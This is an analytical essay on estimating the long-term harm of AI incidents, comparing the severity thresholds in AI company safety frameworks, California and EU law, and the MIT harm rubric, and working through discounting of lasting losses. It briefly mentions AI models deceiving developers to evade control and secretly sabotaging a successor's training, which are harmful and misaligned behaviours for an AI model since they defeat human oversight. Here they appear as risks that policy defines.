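# Estimating the lasting social damage of AI incidents

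## What immediate casualty counts leave out

The lasting social damage of an AI incident is the harm that remains, or first appears, after the event is over. It includes earlier deaths, goods and services that are never produced, public bodies that work less well, and trust that does not return. Official counts of a disaster mostly miss this harm because officials compile them from deaths and losses they can tie directly to the event. For example, government figures put the average death toll of a tropical cyclone in the United States at 24. In *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States*, Young and Hsiang (2024) studied 501 storms and estimated that the average one also hastens between 7,170 and 11,430 deaths over roughly the next 14 years. Almost none of the death certificates mention a storm; they list heart disease, cancer, diabetes and many other causes. Young told Carrier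 Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, that the researchers had thought they might find a delayed effect of six months or a year.

AI systems now fail, or people use them to do harm, often enough that several organisations keep databases of these incidents, and laws in the European Union and California require companies to report the worst ones. These databases and laws rely almost entirely on harm that can be counted soon after the event. Early counts are a decent guide if societies mostly recover within a year or two, but if AI incidents have aftermaths like those of the storms, the counts understate the damage, possibly by a lot, and may also rank incidents in the wrong order. Finding out which is closer to the truth, and for which kinds of incident, requires evidence and careful definitions.

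### The basic terms

An *AI incident* is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm, by misuse or by accident. An example would be criminals using an AI agent to break into a region's hospital network and shut it down. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, has adopted a similar definition. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives it as an event or series of events in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The word "indirectly" is important because it includes harm that an AI system causes through something else.

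Other definitions of an AI incident include some events that harmed no one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions and finds no agreement on whether a near miss counts. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts near misses. California's law covers one kind of event before anyone is harmed, in which a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. The OECD classifies events that could plausibly lead to harm as "hazards" rather than incidents.

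The hospital attack illustrates the remaining terms, with invented numbers. *Immediate harm* means the deaths, injuries and losses that people can count during the event or within weeks of it, such as 40 patients dying while the network is down. *Follow-on harm* is harm the event causes later or indirectly, such as another 160 people dying early over the next five years because scans were delayed, nurses quit and some patients stayed away. *Persistence* is how long an effect lasts and how fast it fades. It is low if the hospitals clear the backlog of scans by spring and high if the nurses never return.

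*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of scenarios in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, uses "persistence" differently, to mean how hard it is to interrupt the system and the harmful process it has started, with economic impact as a proxy. This definition describes the event rather than its aftermath. A hurricane passes within days whatever anyone does, but Young and Hsiang find higher death rates 14 years later. So an event that is easy to interrupt can still have a very long aftermath.

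The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the event. Some of the hospitals' patients would have died in those five years anyway, so only deaths above that number can be attributed to the attack. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so researchers look for a substitute. Young and Hsiang compared each state after a storm with the same state before it, allowing for seasons, temperature and long-run trends. They counted deaths that came earlier than expected, and each added one to the total whether it came a month early or forty years early.

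Estimating the lasting damage of an AI incident requires a comparison with the world in which the event never happened. Blaming that damage on AI also requires a comparison with the same event without the AI, a second counterfactual that is easy to confuse with the first. If the criminals would have broken into the hospitals a month later with ordinary tools, the AI was responsible for little of the attack's damage. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules for deciding which incidents call for an international response on ten cases. It found that nobody can determine whether the harm would have occurred without the AI for a single interaction when the harm builds up over many small ones, as it does when chatbots affect their users' mental health. Another difficult case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where the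 accused already knew some toxicology and no one had confirmed that AI played any part.

The *total-to-immediate ratio* is all the harm over a stated period divided by the immediate harm. For the hospital attack over five years it is:

(40 + 160) ÷ 40 = 5

For the average cyclone, the same calculation gives a ratio between roughly 300 and 480 over 14 years. A ratio is meaningful only with its period, since the hospital attack might have a ratio of 2 after one year and 5 after five. A large ratio can also come from a small denominator. An attack that kills one person on the day and twenty later has a ratio of 21 but does far less damage than the hospital attack. An incident that kills nobody at first has no death ratio. The cyclone ratio also compares 24 deaths that officials attributed directly to storms with thousands estimated by a statistical model.

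The line between immediate and follow-on harm is a convention, and real records don't mark it clearly. The European Commission's draft reporting form has a field for an incident's end date, but as Sidhu and colleagues point out, this could be the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for low-level harms that continue across a large population with no clear start or finish. Their main example is OpenAI's disclosure that around 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. That figure counts users who show the signs, whatever caused them. Before-and-after comparisons are difficult without clear dates, and methods built for disasters will probably be least informative about such harms.

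### Counting one loss twice

There are three broad kinds of lasting effects. Economic effects include lower output, lost jobs and missed schooling. Institutional effects are changes in how well governments, courts, health services and similar bodies work. Effects on trust are changes in people's confidence in those bodies and in one another.

These harms are hard to add up because each can cause the others. After the hospital attack, the region pays to rebuild its network and takes the money from its clinics. Care gets worse, so people trust the clinics less and skip vaccinations and check-ups. More of them fall ill, work less and pay less tax, which cuts the clinics' funding further. Each step harms somebody, but an analyst who adds the cost of the new network to the value of the clinic services it displaced has counted the same money twice. Adding the cost of the illness may count part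 of it a third time.

Young and Hsiang suggest several ways a storm could cause deaths years later. For example, households may spend retirement savings on repairs and have less left for healthcare, and public budgets may shift toward rebuilding and away from things that keep people healthy. The study does not test these conjectures separately. If they are right, some of a storm's "economic damage" and some of its "excess deaths" are the same loss at two stages.

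Sometimes two figures measure the same harm in different units. Floods in the Philippines in early 2023 displaced 266,349 people for an average of about 11 days. UNDRR (2025), the United Nations office for disaster risk, converts this into 7,940 lost life-years, which here means lost time, not deaths (266,349 people times 11 days is about 8,000 years). It then converts the life-years into $87 million of lost productivity. Adding the two figures would count the same days twice, an easy mistake in a table with one column for health and another for money.

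Large headline totals deserve some suspicion. UNDRR's *From billions to trillions* (2025) estimates that disasters cost about $202 billion a year directly and more than $2.3 trillion, about 11 times as much, including cascading and ecosystem costs. How far to believe that ratio depends on whether the added items overlap.

One approach is to pick a single outcome and measure the total effect on it. Young and Hsiang did this by counting deaths from all causes, which captures the effects of spent savings, cut budgets and any other route without a separate estimate for each. But this method reveals little about which route matters, and researchers can't add deaths from a particular route to the total because it already includes them. The method also misses harms that don't affect the chosen outcome. A study that measures only output, for example, would miss the harm to people who can no longer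 trust a court if output never fell.

Refusing to add up any harms is also a mistake. Gomez and colleagues scored two of their incidents, a flood of sexualised deepfakes and the chatbot mental-health cases, at a middling level in several categories of harm at once. Neither incident reached the "severe" level in any category, and the scale had no way to combine scores across categories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem as unsolved, since economic losses, physical injuries, eroded trust and violated rights may have no common measure. Until one exists, it is safer to report each kind of effect in its own units and add two together only where neither plausibly contributes to the other.

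### Three questions that people run together

An argument over how severe AI incidents are can easily be three arguments at once.

In principle, researchers can determine how bad a past incident was, but this takes records, patience and an estimate of what would have happened without the incident.

Safety engineers express the risk of a future incident as some combination of how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues note that some AI risks, such as loss of control, have no relevant history from which to estimate either. Past disasters can still help constrain estimates of severity, but they are much less useful for estimating likelihood.

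Evidence alone cannot settle when a rule or safeguard should take effect; people have to decide. In the British nuclear industry, for example, somebody had to choose the limit above which a risk of death counts as unacceptable, which is one in 10,000 per plant per year. A rule can also be triggered by far less harm than it exists to prevent. One smallpox patient is a small harm, but World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case because of what could follow. Gomez and colleagues want similar triggers for AI, for instance when a model helps someone with a biological weapon, whether or not anyone has been harmed yet.

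Even if AI incidents turned out to do most of their damage over decades, rules based on early casualty counts could still work. A regulator cannot wait 14 years for the full toll, and if later harm rose roughly in proportion to immediate harm, early counts would still identify the right incidents. The regulator would only need to set a lower threshold. The difficulty arises if the ratio of later to immediate harm varies widely between kinds of incident, because an incident with few early deaths and a long aftermath would then fall below any threshold based on early deaths. The spread of these ratios therefore matters at least as much as their average.

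### Borrowing evidence from other disasters

No AI incident has decades of aftermath to study. In 2024 the OECD still called "AI incident" an emerging term. Young and Hsiang, by comparison, had data on storms since 1930 and deaths since 1950, and they needed most of that span to detect an effect that lasts 14 years.

There are many recorded AI incidents, but they are recent, so their long-term effects have had little time to appear. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses a version of the MIT AI Incident Tracker with 1,498 incidents, each rated from 0 to 5 for the severity of ten types of harm, split into direct, indirect and inferred. The indirect ratings improve on a simple body count, but a harm rated 3 could have lasted a month or a generation. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents, and its coding rules call for only the first layer at which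 harm occurred. A faulty output that wrongs one person and later weakens faith in a court is therefore recorded only as a faulty output. That may suit a comparison with what companies disclose, but it makes the data unusable for tracing later effects. The OECD's reporting framework has 29 items, including deaths, injuries, economic losses and the date the incident first occurred, but none for how long the harm lasted.

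The evidence therefore has to come largely from pandemics, financial crises, storms, reactor accidents and infrastructure failures, so any estimate depends on how closely those events resemble AI incidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) mentions comparisons of AI to nuclear fission, the invention of fire, first contact with aliens, climate change and the human brain. Critics of the nuclear comparison object that the two fields differ too much. The review's response is that writers often use the analogy for purposes that do not depend on similarity. That may well be a fair defence in policy debate, but it does not help with estimation, because applying a number from one disaster to another relies entirely on the similarity between them.

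The best historical comparison for an AI incident is an event that caused similar harm, and it hardly matters whether the technologies are alike. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible, though it acknowledges that AI spreads faster and takes far less to build. But if someone used an AI system to make a pathogen, past epidemics would be the best guide to the aftermath, and reactor accidents would add little.

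In a good analogy, the harm should continue for the same reasons as in the AI incident. A blackout spoils vaccines and stops dialysis machines whether it follows a storm or an AI-assisted attack, so a storm is a fair guide to the deaths. It is a poorer guide to the effect on trust, because people may react differently to an attacker, or to a company that ignored warnings, than to the weather.

The disaster used for comparison also needs to be similar in scale. When a hurricane hits one state, other states provide crews, money and hospital beds. A fault in a model used by thousands of organisations might leave few unaffected neighbours to help, so a ratio from a regional disaster could be much too low. The ratio could also be far too high for a small incident, so the cyclone ratio of 300 is not a sound multiplier for losses from an AI-assisted fraud.

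The last requirement is a similar ability to recover, which can differ widely even within one country and one type of disaster. Young and Hsiang find that a storm of the same strength causes nearly three times as many later deaths per head in the states where storms are rarest as it does elsewhere. UNDRR notes that in a small economy a single disaster can wipe out growth and push up debt, which makes the next recovery harder. Hardly anyone has practice at recovering from a serious AI incident, which is a reason to use the higher storm figure. But recovery from an AI incident can also be faster, because a developer can sometimes repair every copy of a faulty system in an afternoon, while repairing flooded houses takes years.

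## What AI severity scales count

The hospital attack described earlier killed 40 patients while the network was down and another 160 over the following five years. California's law on advanced AI defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but it has no rule for how long after an incident to count deaths. Leaving injuries aside, the attack falls below that threshold if officials count only the deaths during the outage, and reaches four times the threshold if they also count the following five years.

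Most AI severity scales either exclude some lasting harms, for instance by counting only direct losses, or don't specify whether to count them. A few explicitly include them. When a scale doesn't specify, whoever applies it has to decide. This matters less in forecasting, because an analyst can add later deaths to a model of a future attack. After a real incident, leaving the choice open probably has much the same effect as exclusion, because officials have to decide within days or weeks, and the later deaths will only ever show up as a statistical excess, with no list of names.

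### What AI companies mean by "severe"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs stronger safeguards, gives the clearest numbers from an AI company. By its definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The definition has no time window, and "economic damage" could cover lost output as well as wrecked property. If a cyberattack lowered output by 0.1% for ten years in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the US economy, the total loss would be about $300 billion before discounting. That would be enough to qualify as severe, but the loss in the first year would be only $30 billion.

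The framework is more restrictive about which dangers OpenAI tracks, requiring a capability to meet five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm and be measurable, and the damage must be large enough to count as severe. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

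The "or" in that last criterion means that some slow harms qualify. OpenAI made AI self-improvement a tracked category in 2025 partly because it considered the risk potentially irremediable. But a slow harm that people could remedy doesn't qualify, even if nobody remedies it for thirty years. If chatbots gradually persuaded a tenth of a country's parents to stop vaccinating their children, health services could feasibly win many of them back, so the capability would not qualify however many children died in the meantime. The rule is defensible because slow, remediable harm leaves time to respond after a model's release. The company also says that its other safeguards address many lesser harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention. Still, the rule excludes some lasting harm, and it is the only explicit exclusion of this kind in the frameworks of the three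 largest American developers.

OpenAI may soon replace the 2025 version of the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* an August 2026 announcement that the framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. The company was still applying it on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described the Astra model as the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December.

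Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no threshold in deaths or dollars for catastrophic risk. It uses the term in its plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A destabilised global system would presumably stay that way for a while, so the definition suggests lasting harm, but it specifies no duration. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still listed as the latest on a page updated on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

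The policy comes closest to a measure of severity in a footnote on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. These are weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19". Anthropic doesn't list the consequences. Reported deaths, excess deaths, lost output and missed schooling would all be reasonable interpretations, but they would give very different estimates of the same pandemic's severity.

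One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems capable of sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe "irreversibly and substantially" more likely, such as a model that secretly tampers with the training of its successor. "Irreversibly" here describes the increase in the probability of catastrophe. According to the policy, irreversible sabotage would generally be sabotage that nobody noticed. An event could therefore cross this threshold without causing immediate harm, which is rare among AI severity scales.

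Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) addresses "severe risks". Its main thresholds are "critical capability levels". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, describes these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. When Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for manipulation, it tied the level to "expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is probability times size, so the phrase could cover an unlikely harm that lasts for decades. But the phrase gives no unit for harm, so nobody outside the company could work out from it whether, say, a million people losing faith in elections for ten years would be severe.

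Vague wording of this kind is common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the researchers found that thresholds often rely on words like "severe" with no measurable condition. Vague wording has one advantage for classifying lasting harm. Anthropic could decide that the slow collapse of a court system is catastrophic, whereas OpenAI would have to show that it met all five criteria. But Anthropic could equally decide that the collapse isn't catastrophic, and outsiders would have no text to cite against that decision.

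### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. New York's RAISE Act uses the same numbers, and both laws require the harm to arise from a single incident.

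The single-incident rule doesn't exclude a death that comes four years later. If a hospital patient dies in 2030 because the 2026 attack delayed a scan, a lawyer could argue that the death arose from the attack, and "materially contribute" leaves room for indirect causes. This would be hard to prove, since nobody can say which of the patients who died would have lived without the delay. The rule does exclude harm that builds up over many small events, such as thousands of separate conversations with a chatbot.

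The California law's money threshold covers only "damage to, or loss of, property". A ruined server counts, but wages that nurses never earn or output that a region never produces would be hard to fit under that wording. The law does not address later deaths, but it seems to exclude most later economic losses, because lasting economic harm mainly takes the form of lost output.

It also covers only harm that results when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be a serious crime if a person did it, or evades the control of its developer or user. A disinformation campaign that people ran with an AI model would generally fall outside the definition, however much it damaged trust.

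OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet these rules. OpenAI (2026) announced it in May as an account of how the company's practices align with the California law and with European rules, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation for the most serious risks. The new document's definition includes the risk that a model plays a material part in one incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. For harm to people, it lists only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. The difference may not matter legally, because the numbers follow the word "including", so they don't limit the definition. But an analyst who used OpenAI's numbers would miss an attack that killed 30 people and disabled 300 for life.

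One company therefore has two definitions of very large harm. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the older threshold is 40 times higher for people and 200 times higher for money. The thresholds also imply different trade-offs between lives and money, at $20 million per person in the newer document ($1 billion for 50 people) and $100 million per person in the older one ($200 billion for 2,000 people). Nobody meant these figures as exchange rates, but they affect whether lasting harm is counted, because much of it is lost income, and a high money threshold makes such losses less likely to count.

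The newer document covers one risk that the older one does not track: harmful manipulation, which includes election interference and influence operations. This risk arguably has the most direct path to lasting damage to trust, but it is the only one of the document's four risk categories for which OpenAI does not yet estimate severity and probability. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release will work better than testing models beforehand.

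### Indirect and irreversible harm in European and OECD definitions

The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. On the wording alone, all 160 of the later hospital deaths would count, because the definition includes indirect deaths.

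The law's reporting deadlines make lasting harms harder to count. A company generally has 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. These deadlines are sensible for a rule meant to raise an alarm, but they also mean that the official record of an incident will mostly consist of what the company knew in the first fortnight.

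The clause on infrastructure counts a disruption only if it is "irreversible," though one might expect that word to mark the worst cases. Engineers can eventually restore nearly any power grid or hospital network, so a strict reading excludes even a month-long blackout, although deaths or ruined property from the blackout could still qualify under the other clauses. The yes-or-no test also doesn't measure how long a disruption's effects persist. The deaths that storms cause over 14 years come from effects that eventually fade, and a test for irreversible disruption would miss that kind of aftermath.

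The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice handles this better. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists characteristics that help make a risk "systemic". One is that the risk can set off other systemic risks or have compounding and cascading effects. Another is that it is difficult or impossible to reverse, meaning that it causes persistent changes that are permanent or take extraordinary effort or resources to repair. This covers the wide range between harm that ends in a week and harm that never ends. However, these characteristics only help a company decide which risks to examine. They have no units or levels, so a risk with a thirty-year aftermath doesn't score higher than one with a three-year aftermath.

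The OECD's definitions resemble the EU's. They include indirect harm, and they class an incident as "serious" if it involves a death, another serious harm, or serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. The OECD also has a higher category, "AI disaster", for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. A disaster's effects can be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting. Few official texts, if any, include lasting harm more explicitly. This has no practical consequence yet, because the OECD's reporting framework leaves out duration.

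### The ten columns of the MIT rubric

Companies and legislators mostly need a single line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, while researchers who compare many incidents need several levels. The most detailed multi-level scale comes from the research group MIT FutureTech. It has five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic, in ten categories of harm. The group built it for an expert survey about harm between 2025 and 2030, but the scale itself has no time window.

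The categories originated at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), but the levels did not. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) sets out CSET's framework for identifying AI harm and leaves severity and spread to future work. The framework counts a harm only if a clear chain of events links it directly to the AI system's behaviour and it would not have happened without that behaviour. For example, it excludes a 2017 crash in which a driverless metro train hit a wall in Delhi, because staff had failed to deploy the brakes after a maintenance check.

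A harm can be quite distant and still have a direct link of this kind. Hoffmann and Frase count a reduction in lifespan as a tangible harm, alongside physical injury. They define financial loss as being unable to keep, have or get something monetary, which seems to include wages someone never earns. They also class loss of trust as an intangible harm, and report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than about tangible ones. The original framework therefore covers much of the long-term harm an incident can cause, but it has no way to grade that harm.

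The *financial loss* column in MIT FutureTech's severity scale counts only "direct" loss in its first four levels: under $10,000, up to $1 million, up to $100 million, and up to $10 billion. The fifth level, economic collapse, covers $100 billion to more than $10 trillion and omits the word "direct". The scale therefore excludes a firm's lost customers or a region's lost output until the damage reaches the fifth level.

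No level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and the *property damage* column has the same gap. A rater must round a $50 billion loss down to Severe or up to Catastrophic. The wording probably favours rounding down, since $50 billion is well short of an economic collapse. Follow-on harm can bring an incident's total into this gap. For example, a direct loss of $5 billion followed by nine times as much in later losses comes to $50 billion.

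The *physical harm* column runs from minor injuries, through injuries without deaths, to between 1 and 99 casualties, then mass casualties up to a million, and finally more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. It sets no time limit on deaths. The hospital attack would be Substantial with 40 deaths and Severe with 200, but an incident that killed 1,000 people immediately would still be Severe if the eventual toll reached 100,000. The middle financial levels are also wide, each spanning a factor of 100. Even if raters could count indirect losses, a total five times the immediate loss would raise an incident from Substantial to Severe only if the immediate loss was already above $20 million. Wide levels make sense when estimates are rough, but they hide most differences in how long the damage lasts.

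The levels in the *infrastructure damage* column mainly track geography, from local disruption to regional, national and global collapse. The only word about time is "brief", at the lowest level. A three-day outage of a national grid would probably get the same rating as a three-month outage, although the longer one would presumably kill far more people.

Only the *Environmental damage* column grades harm by how reversible it is. Its levels rise from minor, reversible damage to mostly or partially reversible damage, then major, long-term effects, then ecosystem collapse and irreversible loss of habitat. The top level is about scale again, with devastation across a continent or the whole planet. There is no obvious reason why a severity score should consider a wetland's recovery but not a health service's. The other columns could adopt the idea fairly easily, though raters would need to know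 that reversible damage is not necessarily reversed quickly.

The remaining columns cover rights, institutions and information. *Differential treatment* rises from noticeable bias through institutionalised discrimination and apartheid-like conditions to oppression on a global scale. The word "institutionalised" implies that the harm will last, but the column doesn't measure how long. Grades for *human and civil rights* and *privacy* depend mostly on the number of people affected. In the privacy column, a breach affecting up to 1,000 people is Minor and one affecting up to a million is Substantial. A leak of passwords gets the same grade as a leak of genomes if it affects the same number of people, although only the passwords can be changed.

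Duration matters most in the *Democratic norms* column, but it comes in only at the Catastrophic level, which mentions "lock-in", meaning a political order that people can no longer undo. Below that, election interference is Minor, the same level as injuries without deaths. Voter suppression and weakened institutions are Substantial, and an authoritarian takeover is Severe. A dictatorship that falls after two years and one that lasts for forty are therefore both Severe, unless somebody judges the second to be locked in.

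Trust appears only once in the rubric, at the top of the column for *toxic and malicious content*, as a "global breakdown of truth and trust". The lower levels of that column cover offensive content, misinformation, harassment, incitement and radicalisation. If an AI failure led half of one country to stop trusting its hospitals for twenty years, a rater would have to score it by some other effect, such as the resulting deaths.

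Where several types of harm are possible, MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level. This avoids counting one loss twice, but Substantial harm of six types scores the same as Substantial harm of one type. Lasting damage is often spread across several types, with moderate effects on health, income and institutions at the same time.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now applies a related scale to real incidents, rating those in the AI Incident Database on five levels in 13 categories. Three of the categories are new: psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A company called Arcola AI uses a language model to assign the levels from reports of each incident. According to MIT, the model's ratings match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' ratings match each other.

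According to the tracker's page, the scale misses "diffuse harms that build up across many events", such as labour displacement, because it rates individual incidents. If 10,000 firms each replaced three workers with software, no single decision would look serious, and the ratings would barely reflect the 30,000 lost jobs.

The method doesn't rule out counting the long aftermath of a single event, but the model can rate only what is in the reports, and most of these probably appear soon after the event. "Negligible" also includes incidents with no reported harm of a given type, so harm that nobody has noticed yet gets the same score as no harm. The score would change only if someone later submitted new reports and the model rated the incident again.

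### The scales compared

In the table, "silent" means that the wording neither includes nor excludes lasting harm.

| Scale | Unit | Time window | Treatment of persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | None | Silent on how long to count; excludes slow harms with a feasible remedy when choosing what to track |
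| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from one incident | None | Silent |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No number; COVID-19 as a benchmark for new weapons | None | Silent on duration; includes irreversibly higher odds of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* | "Severe" harm or scale | None in the phrase | Silent |
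| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, from one incident | None | Silent on later deaths; property wording appears to exclude lost output |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm of other kinds | None for the harm; reports due in 2 to 15 days | Includes indirect harm; counts infrastructure disruption only if irreversible |
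| EU Code of Practice | None | None | Includes cascading and hard-to-reverse effects, without grading them |
| OECD definitions | One death or "serious" harm; "disaster" if a society may be unable to cope | None | Includes indirect harm and, for disasters, long-lasting effects |
| MIT FutureTech rubric | Five levels in ten categories, by deaths, dollars, people affected or description | None; 2025–2030 in the survey | Grades reversibility for the environment only; excludes indirect financial loss below the top level; otherwise mostly silent |
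| MIT, *AI Incident Tracker* | Five levels in 13 categories, per incident | None | Excludes harm that builds up over many events; silent on the aftermath of one event |

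## How the duration of a loss changes its size

Suppose criminals use an AI agent to shut down the ports and banks of a region that produces $200 billion of goods and services a year. The attack immediately costs $10 billion in wrecked equipment and missed trade, and leaves the region producing $2 billion a year less than it otherwise would have. The total damage could be $15 billion or $77 billion, depending on how long the shortfall lasts. A higher discount rate can halve the larger total but barely changes the smaller one.

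### The formula and a worked example

The *present value* of a stream of future losses is its total worth today. The *discount rate* sets how much less a loss counts for each year it lies in the future. At 3%, a dollar lost ten years from now counts as about 74 cents today, and at 7%, about 51 cents. A loss's *half-life* is the time it takes to shrink to half its starting size.

If a yearly loss starts at L and fades at a constant rate d, then after t years it is running at L × e^(−dt). Discounting at rate r multiplies this by e^(−rt). Adding up the result over all future years gives a simple formula:

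Present value = L ÷ (r + d)

The fade rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the half-life. It is about 34.7% a year for a two-year half-life, 3.5% for a twenty-year half-life and zero for a permanent loss. With a two-year half-life and a 3% discount rate, the region's follow-on loss is $2 billion ÷ (0.03 + 0.347), or $5.3 billion. Adding the immediate $10 billion loss brings the total to about $15 billion. The table gives the total for other cases.

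| Discount rate | Two-year half-life | Twenty-year half-life | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $15 billion | $29 billion | $39 billion |
| 3% | $15 billion | $41 billion | $77 billion |
| 0% | $16 billion | $68 billion | No finite total |

Fading and discounting have the same effect in the formula, so whichever is faster mostly determines the total loss. With a two-year half-life, the loss fades so quickly that the discount rate hardly matters. If the loss is permanent, only discounting keeps the total finite, and raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cuts the follow-on loss from $67 billion to $29 billion.

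Early counts are almost useless for telling these cases apart. Even with perfect records, the damage counted after one year would be $11.7 billion if the loss had a half-life of two years, and about $12 billion if the half-life was twenty years or the loss was permanent.

The formula describes a drop in the *level* of output, where the region falls below its old path and then grows as fast as before. As it stands, the formula can't handle a case where growth itself slows and the gap keeps widening. If the attack permanently cut the region's annual growth rate by 0.1 percentage points, output would be $0.2 billion lower after the first year, but the gap would reach 1% of output after ten years and nearly 5% after fifty.

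A fixed percentage gap grows in dollars if the economy grows. The example assumes a constant loss of $2 billion a year, after inflation. If the region would instead have grown by 1.5% a year and stays 1% below that path forever, the growth offsets half of a 3% discount rate, and the follow-on loss doubles from $67 billion to $133 billion. Treating "1% of output" and "$2 billion a year" as the same thing can therefore make an estimate wrong by a factor of two.

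Economists call a lasting fall in output after a temporary shock *hysteresis*. *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, cites a strict definition from 1989, under which unemployment shows hysteresis if its current level depends on past levels with coefficients that sum to 1. In the simplest version, the gap left by a shock is a fixed fraction of the previous year's gap. With a fraction of 0.97, the gap halves about every 23 years, and with a fraction of 1 it never closes. Telling 0.97 from 1 takes decades of data, so claims that a loss is permanent usually rest on an assumption about what happens after the records end.

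### Why some losses last

People who are out of work lose skills, and young people miss the first jobs in which they would have learned them. The economist James Tobin, quoted by Cerra and colleagues, warned in 1980 that a decade of weak labour markets would damage workers' skills "far beyond the remedial capacity of supply-oriented measures". Lost schooling has a similar effect, but later. An eight-year-old who misses several months of school loses no wages until about age 18, and may then earn less for over forty years. A ten-year delay cuts the present value of that loss by about a quarter at a 3% discount rate and by half at 7%, so a high rate makes harm to children look small.

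Firms with falling sales also put off buying equipment and cut research. A firm can buy the equipment a year later, but lost research may be harder to make up because later discoveries build on earlier ones. In some models that Cerra and colleagues review, a temporary fall in demand reduces employment, which slows the growth of knowledge and leaves output permanently lower. For example, an economy that loses one full year of progress and then returns to its usual growth of 1.5% stays about 1.5% below its old path.

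Borrowing to pay for repairs doesn't in itself add to their cost, because the repayments, discounted at the loan's interest rate, are worth what the region borrowed. Debt causes further loss only through its side effects, for instance if higher taxes discourage investment or the region can no longer afford to respond to the next disaster.

Damaged health lowers output because people who are ill work less, and relatives may give up work to look after them. This loss usually ends when those affected die, which can be sixty years later if they were children. Some of the illness appears late, as with the deaths in the 14 years after a cyclone, so the yearly loss may rise before it falls. The formula assumes a loss is largest at the start, so an analyst who fits it to the first two years of such an illness would get the total badly wrong.

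A shock can also change what people believe about risk. Cerra and colleagues describe the 2008 financial crisis as having scarred the memories of investors, firms, workers and consumers. Suppose a bank had assumed that an attack like the one in the example would happen once in a thousand years, and now assumes once in twenty, so it holds more cash and lends less. Ten years without an attack would do little to change this estimate, because that would happen about 60% of the time even if the risk really were one in twenty in any given year. Beliefs about rare events can therefore last a long time without anyone being unreasonable. If the bank's new belief is correct, some of its caution is a sensible response to a danger that already existed and that the attack only revealed.

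Rules that governments adopt in reaction to an event can last even longer, because they stay in force until somebody repeals them. If regulators made the region's banks confirm every large payment by hand, at a cost of $100 million a year, the present value of that cost at a 3% discount rate would be $3.3 billion, a third of the immediate damage. The rule might also prevent a second attack, and an estimate of the damage should subtract that benefit.

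### What makes losses fade

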